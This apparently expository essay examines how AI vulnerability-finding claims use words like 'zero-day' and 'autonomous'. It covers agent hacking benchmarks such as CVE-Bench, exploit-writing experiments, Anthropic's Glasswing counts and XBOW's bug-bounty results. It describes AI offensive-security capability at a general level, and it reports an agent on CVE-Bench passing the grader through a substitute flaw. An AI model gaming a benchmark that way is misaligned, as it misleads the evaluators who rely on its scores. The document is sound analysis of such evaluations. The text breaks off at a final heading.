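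Daniel Kang, who co-wrote both papers, told IT Brew that the leading AI companies had tested their models before release and found them no better than automatic scanners at finding vulnerabilities. He thought they had reached this conclusion because they treated the model as a chatbot, with a person relaying information about the website, when an agent could examine the site directly. On the group's benchmark, the team of agents found several flaws while ZAP and Metasploit found none, which supports Kang's point whether or not the flaws are called zero-days.

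The clearest misreading is in Chu's (2026) *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026. Chu writes that the agent teams exploited "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities", but all of the vulnerabilities were already in a public catalogue when the first version of the agent-teams paper came out. Chu had just explained, correctly, that one-days are disclosed but unpatched, and a reader who knows that definition will naturally take zero-days to be undisclosed. The author of a systematic review reads more carefully than most people, so if the paper's title and the definition in its abstract misled Chu, the practitioners' concern was reasonable.

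Some errors in these accounts don't come from the word "zero-day". Chu reports the April paper's 87% without mentioning that the agent had descriptions of the flaws, and calls the scanners that scored 0% commercial when they were open-source. IBM's headline, *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities*, also omits the descriptions, though the article mentions them. The headline also generalises from fifteen selected flaws to one-days as a whole. People drop conditions when they summarise. Using a term that already has another meaning makes this worse, because readers who aren't given the special definition will assume the usual one without noticing that anything is missing.

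### "Zero-day" as a benchmark setting

The same group then applied the term in a benchmark that other people use, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). It contains forty critical vulnerabilities, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, in free, open-source web applications. An agent can attempt each one in two settings. In the "one-day" setting, it receives the description from the US government's vulnerability database. In the "zero-day" setting, it receives only the application's address, basic instructions and a list of eight acceptable goals, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a secret database table.

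In this third meaning, "zero-day" refers to what the tester leaves out of the prompt, and the rules for selecting flaws don't depend on when the model's training data ends. The forty flaws can therefore be "zero-days" for any current or future model.

The early results were modest. Zhu and colleagues report in their results section that agents using GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, exploited up to 13% of the flaws in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. The paper's introduction, however, gives 13% as the best one-day rate, so anyone quoting these figures should say which section they come from.

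CVE-Bench also has a version of the flusity-CMS problem. Its automatic grader checks whether an agent has achieved one of the eight goals, not which flaw it used. One of the forty entries concerns a payroll program that mishandles input on a particular page. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, ignored that page, found a different SQL injection flaw in the login form and got in as the administrator. The grader counted this as a success. Zhu and colleagues found the substitution in the agent's logs and noted that the login flaw was easier to find than the listed one. A high score on CVE-Bench therefore shows that an agent can break into these applications, but not necessarily through the listed vulnerabilities.

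AI companies have adopted the benchmark together with its vocabulary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a score of 90%, against 87% for the previous model, on 34 of the forty challenges in the "zero-day prompt configuration". The tests were demanding in that the model had no access to the applications' source code and OpenAI measured the success rate of single attempts, not the best of five. But the flaws had been public for about twenty months when the model was released in February 2026, so its training data could have included descriptions of them. OpenAI's security experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward.

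The system card handles the term better than the 2024 title does. It applies "zero-day" to the prompt, not to the vulnerabilities, and immediately explains that the model gets a general description of the task instead of a description of the flaw. Anyone who shortened this to "GPT-5.3-Codex exploits 90% of zero-days" would be responsible for the error.

Other researchers have dealt with training cutoffs without using the word "zero-day". To check for data contamination, *SEC-bench* (2025), a benchmark of security tasks such as triggering and repairing known flaws, compares two models' results on fifteen flaws from before each model's cutoff and fifteen from after it. Neither model did consistently better on the older flaws. On most measures the difference was about 6.7 percentage points, or one flaw out of fifteen, in one direction or the other. The comparison is too small to rule out an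 effect of memory, but readers learn that the later flaws were newer than the training data and are not led to believe anything else about them.

### Exploits with nothing to copy

Rohlf's critique concluded that there was little evidence that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. That was fair in April 2024 but no longer holds. Two experiments from 2026 removed the possibility he had worried about, that an agent was finding other people's exploits and reusing them.

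Heelan described the first of them in January 2026, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. It concerned QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. An agent built on Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had found an unreported flaw in QuickJS. Heelan then asked agents based on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for it. No public exploit existed, so the agents had to develop their own by reading the source code, running the program and experimenting.

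Heelan set six scenarios with different goals and different combinations of the protections modern systems use against such attacks. The agents produced more than forty distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most successes took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or around $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel. An automatic check confirmed each success by testing whether the program could do something it normally can't, such as start another program.

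QuickJS is a much easier target than a browser. Heelan points out that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times larger and more complex. He says success on QuickJS doesn't prove that agents could exploit those engines. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the protections, as exploits written by humans usually do.

Heelan calls the flaw a zero-day, and practitioners would agree, since it was previously unknown and had no public exploit. It would not have been a zero-day for the agents that wrote the exploits under the definition in the Illinois abstract, because Heelan had already picked out the flaw for them to exploit. The Illinois agents had to find publicly known flaws themselves.

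The second experiment used published flaws but gave the agents no access to anything others had written about exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on recent patches, with the usual safeguards turned off. A patch shows what changed in the software, and an attacker can often work backwards from that to the flaw. This used to take specialists days or weeks, which gave users time to install the fix.

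The researchers began with eighteen patches to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The models received the code change, a severity rating and copies of the program from before and after the fix. They had no internet access and did not see the original bug report or the example that came with it. The first task was to crash the old version but not the new one, which shows that the model has found the right flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, did this for fourteen of the eighteen patches. The second task was to turn the crash into an exploit that could run the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview did so for eight patches, in roughly twelve hours in total, and Opus 4.8 did so for two. These exploits worked against the JavaScript component alone, not a complete browser with its other defences.

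A second set consisted of 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not available. Each would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The models had the program files from before and after the patch, a partial reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws and took full control through eight, at an average cost of about $2,000 for each of the eight. No other model tested took full control.

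Xiao and colleagues also avoided the grading problem in CVE-Bench. A second AI system checked that each Windows exploit used the assigned flaw, not an unrelated one, and reran the exploit on a fresh machine.

This is close to the test Rohlf had asked for, except that the models had the patch, which usually reveals much more than a CVE description. They still had to write the exploits themselves. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark from the same year, offers similar evidence on a larger scale. It measures whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into working exploits, and reports 157 for Claude Mythos Preview and 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

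All 21 Windows flaws in the Anthropic study became public after the training cutoffs of all the models tested, and the fourteen flaws in the Illinois study became public after GPT-4's cutoff. Zhu and colleagues called the Illinois flaws zero-days, while Xiao and colleagues called the Anthropic flaws n-days and kept "zero-day" for flaws that a program's maintainers don't know about. Absence from the model's training data was a condition of the Illinois definition but only a detail of the Anthropic study's set-up.

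Using the established term, "n-day", did not make the finding sound less serious. Xiao and colleagues argue that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch leads attackers to the flaw. They calculate that, at the usual pace of automatic Windows updates, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of the machines received the patch. A correspondent made a similar point during the original dispute, after Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended the critique to a security mailing list. The correspondent answered that the important thing was how fast flaws were exploited compared with how fast they were patched, and that the people doing the patching were losing. Koshy replied that this was probably a separate issue.

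### The 2024 title in established terms

The paper could have used practitioners' existing terms and been called *Teams of LLM Agents Can Find and Exploit Some N-Day Web Vulnerabilities Without a Description*. "N-day" means that the flaws were already public. "Some" reflects a success rate of 42% in five attempts, or about six of the fourteen flaws. The abstract should state that the flaws were newer than the training data, as evidence that the model was not remembering the answers.

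The longer title also uses the word "find" to state that the agents can discover flaws, which the original title only implied with "zero-day". The April paper's agent could exploit flaws but could rarely find them, and the advance in June was that a team of agents could do both.

The revised title no longer suggests that such agents could do the same to a flaw that nobody had reported. The authors had some grounds for expecting this, but in 2024 it was a prediction that their experiment did not test. By January 2026, Heelan's discovery agent had found an unreported flaw in QuickJS, and the exploit-writing agents had shown that it could be exploited.

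## What is being counted when AI is said to find zero-days

Practitioners had no reason to object to the word "zero-day" when Heelan's agent found an unreported flaw in QuickJS. AI systems have since produced such findings by the thousand, and the dispute has moved from the word to the numbers. A company that announces a thousand zero-days may be counting suspected flaws, crashes, flaws that maintainers have accepted as real, or working exploits. For the same search, the largest of these counts can be more than a hundred times the smallest.

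### From a suspicion to an attack

Suppose Hallbook lets clubs upload floor plans, and a small C program shrinks the images to fit the page. Someone asks an AI agent to search that program for flaws. The agent reads the code and lists 120 suspected flaws. Many will prove harmless, perhaps because another part of the program catches the mistake.

The agent then tries to make image files that trigger the suspected problems, and thirty of the files crash the program. A crash is better evidence than a suspicion because anyone can run the file and reproduce it. But several files can trigger the same bug, and after sorting them the agent has twelve distinct bugs.

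Hallbook's makers receive all twelve. They already knew about two, and they judge three others to be ordinary bugs that nobody could use to do harm. They confirm the remaining seven as vulnerabilities. Five of these get CVE numbers, and the company fixes the other two without announcing it. After another week, the agent has turned one of the seven into a working exploit that runs an attacker's code on the server, but no criminal ever uses any of the twelve.

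| Stage | What it establishes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | the code looks wrong | 120 |
| Reproduced crash | some input makes the program fail | 30, from 12 distinct bugs |
| Maintainer-confirmed flaw | the people responsible for the program accept that it is a vulnerability | 7 |
| CVE | the flaw has a public catalogue number | 5 |
| Working exploit | someone can use the flaw to do harm | 1 |
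| Use in the wild | attackers have used it | 0 |

The agent's owners could truthfully announce 120 potential flaws, seven zero-days or one way to take over a server.

Real searches narrow in much the same way. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a post on a security blog, describes a chain of four agents. The first goes through a program file by file and typically writes hundreds of mostly incomplete reports. The second works out which of the suspect parts of the code an input can reach, the third triggers a few crashes, and the fourth tries to turn those crashes into exploits.

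The stages don't always come in this order. Attackers may use a flaw before the software's maintainers know about it, and some flaws never cause a crash. For example, a program with an SQL injection flaw usually keeps running while it leaks data, so a tester has to reproduce the leak instead of a crash.

### Anthropic's counts in 2026

Anthropic published several totals in 2026 that count its models' findings at different stages. In February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model current versions of the programs and ordinary analysis tools, without special instructions, and concentrated on memory-safety errors, which are easier to verify than mistakes that leave a program running. Some crashes are not serious vulnerabilities, so the model then removed duplicates and reassessed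 the rest, and human researchers validated each flaw.

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) called the flaws the model found "previously unknown zero-day vulnerabilities" and said some could crash a system while others could corrupt memory. The flaws had passed a human check, but Anthropic had only begun reporting them, so most maintainers had not yet given an opinion.

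A month later, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them high-severity. The 22 is much smaller than the 500, but it was counted at a later stage, after the software's own makers had assessed the flaws, whereas the 500 were flaws that Anthropic's reviewers had accepted.

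In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. In May, it announced that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. In the headline *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026), Daily Security Review called all of them CVEs, a status several stages past discovery. For the open-source part of the work, Anthropic was then reporting 88 flaws with a CVE number or a GitHub Security Advisory, a similar public notice, according to a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026). It had sent 1,596 reports to maintainers and knew of 97 patches.

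Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few of the flaws had been patched and suspected something "fishy about the data". Some of the delay had ordinary causes. Most of the reports were still early in the 90 days maintainers normally get before publication, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

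By 2 November the totals were much larger. Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard that covers only the open-source work. They correspond to the stages as follows.

| Stage | Anthropic's figure on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaw or crash | 37,966 candidates |
| Confirmed by an outside security firm | 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 went directly from Anthropic |
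| Confirmed by maintainers | no figure; maintainers had answered 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws |
| CVE | 230 |
| Working exploit | no figure |
| Use in the wild | no figure |

The first row combines two stages, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that its models produced. Calling all 37,966 candidates zero-days would be a mistake, because the outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six.

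The 6,009 confirmed findings are better evidence, but they aren't all zero-days either. They include real flaws that had already been reported, and others that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is the share of the 6,376 reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real. The rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic sends the ones that look more serious for review first.

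Most of the reports that maintainers received had not been through this review, and some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that the 3,225 reports it sent directly may contain false positives. A report counts as "acknowledged" once a maintainer has answered it, even if the answer was that the flaw isn't real.

Even the CVE figure isn't an exact count of flaws. On Anthropic's public list, at least four findings have two CVE numbers each, while some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing any notice. The listed flaws also vary greatly in importance. One lets an attacker completely bypass the login in the messaging program Rocket.Chat, and another is a low-severity memory error in the encryption library wolfSSL.

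Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings, although patches arrive late. That seems right, because a maintainer who releases a fix has usually decided that something was wrong, and has no stake in Anthropic's totals.

### The VulnCheck review

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, gave the harshest assessment of these figures. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and its researcher Patrick Garrity had been comparing Anthropic's claims with public records since April. He used Anthropic's ledger, a public list in which each finding appears at first only as a coded fingerprint. Once Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint.

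Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Another 193 were waiting to be reported, and the remaining 2,073 were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes, and called the project's results a "staggering failure".

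Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's dashboard and found that the individual numbers were right but that VulnCheck had chosen the less favourable count of fixes. The ledger marked 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard listed 629 for which maintainers had released a patch. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

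The choice between the ledger and the dashboard matters most for the trend. Garrity (2026) noted the same discrepancy in his September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421. The dashboard figure therefore rose by 208 in two months, while the ledger figure rose by 15.

Dividing fixes by all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the candidates, but the 629 patches are about 12% of the reported findings. Even 12% is a low share, and it doesn't show how many of the other reports were wrong, unimportant or waiting for a busy volunteer.

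VulnCheck's criticism is stronger on the work the project creates for maintainers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that the company didn't have enough people to validate its findings. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had dealt publicly with 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine still awaited a decision. If the reports had skipped the outside firms' review, these results don't contradict the 94.2%, but they show how much a maintainer's experience can differ from that figure.

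Duplicates can also inflate the count. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November, including the number of findings reported, after discovering that many findings were duplicates of its other findings.

Anthropic had not replied to the magazine's request for comment when Poireault wrote about the review on 11 November. One of VulnCheck's questions was how the true positive rate could rise while duplicates and withdrawals increased. Anthropic's published definitions address this, because they count a duplicate of a real flaw as a true positive. Cornelißen adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products, so neither side's figures cover the whole project.

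### How many of the flaws attackers use

VulnCheck also counted CVEs that credit Anthropic, using a wider range of records than the ledger. It found 442, and attackers had exploited two of them (0.45%) in the wild. One of the two is an SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites and newsletters. VulnCheck puts the exploited share of recorded flaws in general at about 1.4%, as the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026.

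At the general rate, attackers would have used about six of the 442 flaws. They used two, but the numbers are small, and the share may grow because many of the flaws had been public for only a few months. One would expect a low rate of exploitation in any large set of CVEs, because attackers ignore the great majority of flaws, whoever finds them.

It is also a poor measure of whether the search was worthwhile. If an AI finds a dangerous flaw and everyone installs the patch before criminals learn of it, the flaw is counted as never exploited, alongside thousands that nobody would have bothered to exploit.

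### The SQLite flaw that attackers reportedly knew about

As far as anyone knows, attackers were also unaware of most of the flaws in Anthropic's totals. In July 2025, however, Walker (2025) announced in *A summer of security* that Google's Big Sleep, the agent that had found a flaw in unreleased SQLite code the year before, had found another SQLite flaw. This one, CVE-2025-6965, was "known only to threat actors and was at risk of being exploited". Walker believed it was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

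If Google is right, this was a zero-day in the sense that worries defenders most, because attackers knew about the flaw before the vendor did. It had nearly reached the last stage by the time the maintainers knew that the first had begun.

To explain the basis for the claim, a Google spokesperson told the news site The Record that the company's threat analysts had found traces of attackers "staging a zero day" but could not tell which flaw they meant to use (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). The analysts passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. Joyce (2025), who headed Google's threat intelligence work, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that without Big Sleep a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand.

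The claim therefore rests on three judgements by Google: that the traces came from people preparing to attack through an undisclosed flaw, that Big Sleep found the same flaw, and that the attackers were likely to use it if nobody intervened. Outsiders can't check any of these, because Google declined to identify the attackers or describe the traces. It may have had a good reason, since publishing those details could have helped the attackers avoid detection next time.

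The public record confirms that a person and an AI agent at Google found a real flaw in SQLite, and that its developers fixed it before the public heard about any planned attack. It does not show what the attackers knew or intended. Coopersmith's *SQLite* (2025) notes that the fix was in a version released on 28 June 2025, seventeen days before Google's announcement. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits a member of Google's Threat Analysis Group "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

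"Foiled" may also be an overstatement. SQLite is built into many other programs, and a fix protects their users only when those programs adopt it. A later post collected by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links the same patch to an SQLite flaw that Android's June 2026 security bulletin marked as exploited, but the poster was only guessing that the two flaws are the same. If they are, someone exploited it, though perhaps only after the fix came out.

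The case also shows how much judgements of severity can vary. Google, which issued the CVE for this flaw, called it critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, rates it 9.8 out of 10 (critical) on an older scale and 7.2 (high) on a newer one. In SQLite's own, milder description, an attacker who can already insert arbitrary database commands might be able to make the program read past the end of a list. SQLite's developers argue more generally that someone with that much access can already disable the system using valid commands, so a bug that lets them crash it is not a new vulnerability. They also complain that third parties write the CVEs for their program, often without consulting them.

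### Does "zero-day" imply a usable weapon?

Practitioners who are sceptical of the large totals generally accept that AI is good at finding unknown flaws. Garrity says so in both his autumn reviews. The sceptics object that people mostly hear about zero-days after someone has used one in a break-in, so "500 zero-days" brings to mind 500 weapons, though most of what the models find is much less than that.

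Garrity found that, among the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The figures could differ for flaws that maintainers had not yet rated. In May, Stenberg saw five findings that Anthropic's report on curl had described as confirmed reduced to a single low-severity vulnerability.

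Even a serious flaw with a reproducible crash may be far from a working exploit. When Xiao and colleagues tested models on Windows patches, Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the system through 15 of the 21 flaws but could not take control through any of them. Mythos Preview crashed it through 18 and took control through eight. Counting only crashes would have made the two models look almost equally dangerous.

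The reply is that a flaw can be a zero-day without being usable in an attack. Three of the five established definitions don't require an attack, a working exploit or any particular severity. Ben Asher and colleagues used "zero-day" in this way for the 500 flaws found by Opus 4.6, defining it as a flaw "unknown to the software’s maintainers". A minor unreported flaw is a zero-day under that definition. Only the definitions based on attacks, such as the one Google's analysts use for their annual count, would exclude it.

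This is correct as a point about definitions, but it applies to fewer of the findings than it seems to. A zero-day must first be a vulnerability, which under the CVE Program's rules means that somebody could exploit it to do some kind of damage. If Stenberg was right, the nineteen curl reports he rejected did not describe zero-days of any severity. The same is true of an unknown share of the 37,966 candidates. Garrity also found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so under most definitions these were no longer zero-days when reported.

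A better argument against dismissing the less alarming flaws is that whether someone can exploit a flaw depends partly on who is trying. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14 and took full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had put in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's ratings are based on human attackers and may need to change. A flaw that looks useless to attackers today may be exploitable with the next model, which is a reason to fix it but not to count it as exploitable now.

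Practitioners and AI companies could both keep their preferred sense of "zero-day" if totals came with the stage the flaws had reached and the name of whoever assessed them. The Firefox announcement did this by reporting 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla had rated high-severity. The phrase "more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities" omits who assigned the severity, how many of the flaws anyone had checked and whether the maintainers agreed.

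## What "autonomous" can mean, and what people still did

Even exact counts of the flaws a company's AI found and the number maintainers accepted don't show how much of the work people did. Companies and researchers often address this by calling the work "autonomous". The word can mean that a program ran without anyone operating it, chose its own steps, or did something nobody had asked for. A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another.

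### Automation and autonomy

Suppose Hallbook's makers run a scanner on their program every night. Each time, it submits the same four hundred awkward inputs to every form and lists the ones that cause an error. This is automation, in which a fixed procedure runs unattended.

Suppose they give an AI agent a test copy of Hallbook and ask it to find a way in. The agent tries the login page, gives up, notices that the search page behaves oddly and writes a small program to investigate. An agent that chooses its own steps like this, instead of following a preset sequence, has some autonomy.

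Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes the distinction between "automated" and "autonomous" from robotics. A factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times is automated, while an autonomous robot has to handle situations it wasn't programmed for. He argues that security companies blur the two in their marketing, and that customers who believe a tool is autonomous may stop supervising it just when it needs supervision. The practice predates hacking with language models. According to *Cyber Autonomy* (2020), many vendors were already promoting network automation programs as "cyber autonomy".

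To replace the single word, Mayoral-Vilches proposes six levels, adapted from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles.

| Level | Division of work | His example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a person works without any tools | impossible in practice |
| 1 | a person makes every decision and uses tools for particular jobs | Metasploit |
| 2 | the AI suggests a plan and a person carries it out | PentestGPT |
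| 3 | the AI plans, scans and exploits in well-defined cases, and a person handles the exceptions and checks the results | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | the AI also proposes or applies countermeasures, with a person overseeing it | CAI |
| 5 | the AI does everything, in all conditions, without a person | none |

The scale usefully shows that "autonomous" is a matter of degree, but it combines how many kinds of work the AI does with how closely people supervise it. An agent that found and exploited flaws for a year without human involvement would stay at Level 3 if it never proposed a countermeasure. Levels 4 and 5 cover the same tasks and differ only in supervision. Mayoral-Vilches also has a stake in the ranking. His company makes CAI, the only example at Level 4, although he describes even CAI as "semi-autonomous" in practice.

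### A contest with nobody in the loop

Security researchers had a stricter benchmark nearly a decade before this scale. On 4 August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven machines competed for almost ten hours, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Each had to find and patch flaws in software that nobody had analysed, and find its opponents' weaknesses before the opponents did.

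The organisers made it physically impossible for people to help. Communications of the ACM reported that the machines ran on a stage with no outside network connection, and that the only data link was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs. The machines' builders watched from a lounge next to the stage, "helpless to intervene".

The machines found some flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and one machine found a version of a notorious bug in the email program Sendmail. Researchers had published papers on why automatic tools couldn't find that bug.

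The winner, Mayhem, then played against fourteen human teams at the hacker convention DEF CON. The contest's organisers, LegitBS (2016), called it the "first autonomous computer system" to take part. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, less than 2% behind the team above it and well short of the winning team's 113,555. It had been ahead of human teams at several moments during the contest.

"Autonomous" was a fair word for Mayhem, because no one touched it during the Cyber Grand Challenge and it had to decide what to do about software it had never seen. But the challenge, the field's strictest test of autonomy, required only that nobody intervene during the run. Beforehand, DARPA had chosen the programs, written the rules and supplied a purpose-built operating system, and the teams had spent two years building their machines.

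### The jobs a person may keep

Asking which jobs people kept is more informative than asking whether the system was autonomous. Before a run, people may choose the target, build the scaffold, and supply accounts or documents. During the run, people may approve steps at an approval gate, where the system stops until a person lets it continue. Afterwards, people may choose among the results of many runs and check whether those results are right.

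Any of these can be trivial or amount to most of the work. Typing a web address takes seconds, but picking out the one flawed file in a large program might take an expert weeks. A login may give access to pages that an outsider could never reach, as it did for the Illinois agents that attacked flusity-CMS. If an AI produces a hundred reports and only one is right, the person who recognises that one has helped find the flaw.

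### Fifteen test flaws and fifty live websites

The University of Illinois group used "autonomously" in the title of *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), two months before its paper on one-days. The group built fifteen websites, each with a flaw, on isolated machines and had a GPT-4 agent attack them. The agent exploited eleven of the fifteen within five attempts, and 42.7% of individual attempts succeeded.

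The researchers used "autonomously" to mean that the agent got no feedback from a person once it had started. They also did not tell it which type of flaw to look for. The agent chose its own steps. In one run it tried a default password, and when that failed it moved on to SQL injection and worked out which form the site was vulnerable to. Some successful attacks took more than forty actions, including false starts.

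GPT-4 worked unaided during the attack, but most of its success depended on material that the researchers had given it beforehand. They wrote a detailed prompt that encouraged the agent to be creative and to change strategy when it failed, and they supplied six public documents about web hacking, five of which covered particular types of attack in the test. When they removed both the prompt and the documents, the success rate within five attempts fell from 73.3% to about 13%. Removing either one was enough to keep the agent from exploiting any of the five flaws that the researchers had rated hard.

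The title also suggests that the agent can hack real websites, but the result there was much weaker. The researchers picked about fifty live sites, leaving out obviously safe ones and favouring old ones that nobody seemed to maintain. The agent found one cross-site scripting flaw, on a site that held no personal information. The researchers tried to warn the site's owner but couldn't find contact details.

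Rohlf (2024) published his reply, *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, on 19 February, while the paper was still circulating among AI researchers. He pointed out that sqlmap and Burp, which security testers had used for years, could already find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs. He had automated the most complex of the successful attacks more than fifteen years earlier. Guessing passwords, another of the fifteen tests, needs no intelligence if the attacker has a good list.

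Fang and colleagues had compared their agent's cost with that of a human analyst, at roughly $10 against $80 per website, but not with these tools. Rohlf argued that without that comparison, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker any advantage. Outsiders also could not judge how hard the tests were, because the researchers withheld their prompts, documents and website details to avoid helping criminals. Rohlf found this precaution strange, since none of the attacks was new.

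Rohlf was right to criticize the missing comparison, and the group's next paper included two scanners, which exploited none of the flaws it tested. But the criticism doesn't support his title. If sqlmap can carry out an attack, a fixed procedure is enough for that attack, but it doesn't follow that GPT-4 was using one. The agent switched between types of attack according to what it saw, which distinguishes autonomy from automation. Rohlf had shown only that the agent's autonomy might not be worth much.

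### XBOW's "fully autonomous" tester

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws in a company's systems, and many companies run theirs on the platform HackerOne. In June 2025, an AI tool from the start-up XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. In August, XBOW (2025) announced that it had reached first place worldwide.

In *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW called its tool a "fully autonomous AI-driven penetration tester" that "requires no human input". A penetration tester tries to break into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. According to the same post, staff helped to sort through the programmes' rules, which are often hard for software to read, to establish what the tool was allowed to test. They didn't always succeed, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. The company also built software to rank possible targets.

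Automatic "validators" first tested each finding. For cross-site scripting, for example, a validator opened the page in an ordinary browser to check whether the planted script ran. XBOW's security team then reviewed the findings before submitting them, because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor at New York University who works on XBOW, stressed the importance of validating findings without a language model. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he told an audience he hoped he had given them good reasons not to trust a language model's report of a vulnerability. Much of XBOW's success came from combining an autonomous agent, which decided where to look and what to try, with fixed, automated procedures that often checked whether it had found anything.

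XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. When it posted the results, companies had fixed 130 of the reported flaws and accepted another 303, and 158 reports were still new or under review. Another 208 were duplicates. Companies marked 209 as "informative", which generally means that they saw no need to act. A further 36 were classed as not applicable, and XBOW's own team had closed most of those. XBOW explains that many "informative" reports concerned flaws that a programme's rules excluded. Even so, these figures contradict its statement in the same post that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem.

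Mayoral-Vilches concludes that people and AI achieved the result together. He counts the review before submission as human involvement, and says a system isn't fully autonomous if a person can veto its results. That seems too strict as a test of who found the flaws. A human bug hunter whose employer reads her reports before they go out has still found the flaws by herself. And HackerOne would have required the review no matter how good the tool was.

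How much the review mattered depends on how many findings the staff rejected, which XBOW left out of its post. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, put the tool's rate of false findings at 0% to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. If he meant the rate before the review, the reviewers had few false findings to reject.

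The phrase "requires no human input" is harder to defend. De Moor told CyberScoop that a person has to choose the tool's targets and may give it login details. If a task takes more than a hundred attempts, he takes it as a sign that engineers need to adjust the system. Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, described XBOW as "autonomous within the scope you set for it". His description is more accurate than either the company's slogan or Mayoral-Vilches's verdict that the AI was only an assistant.

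### One useful report among fifty

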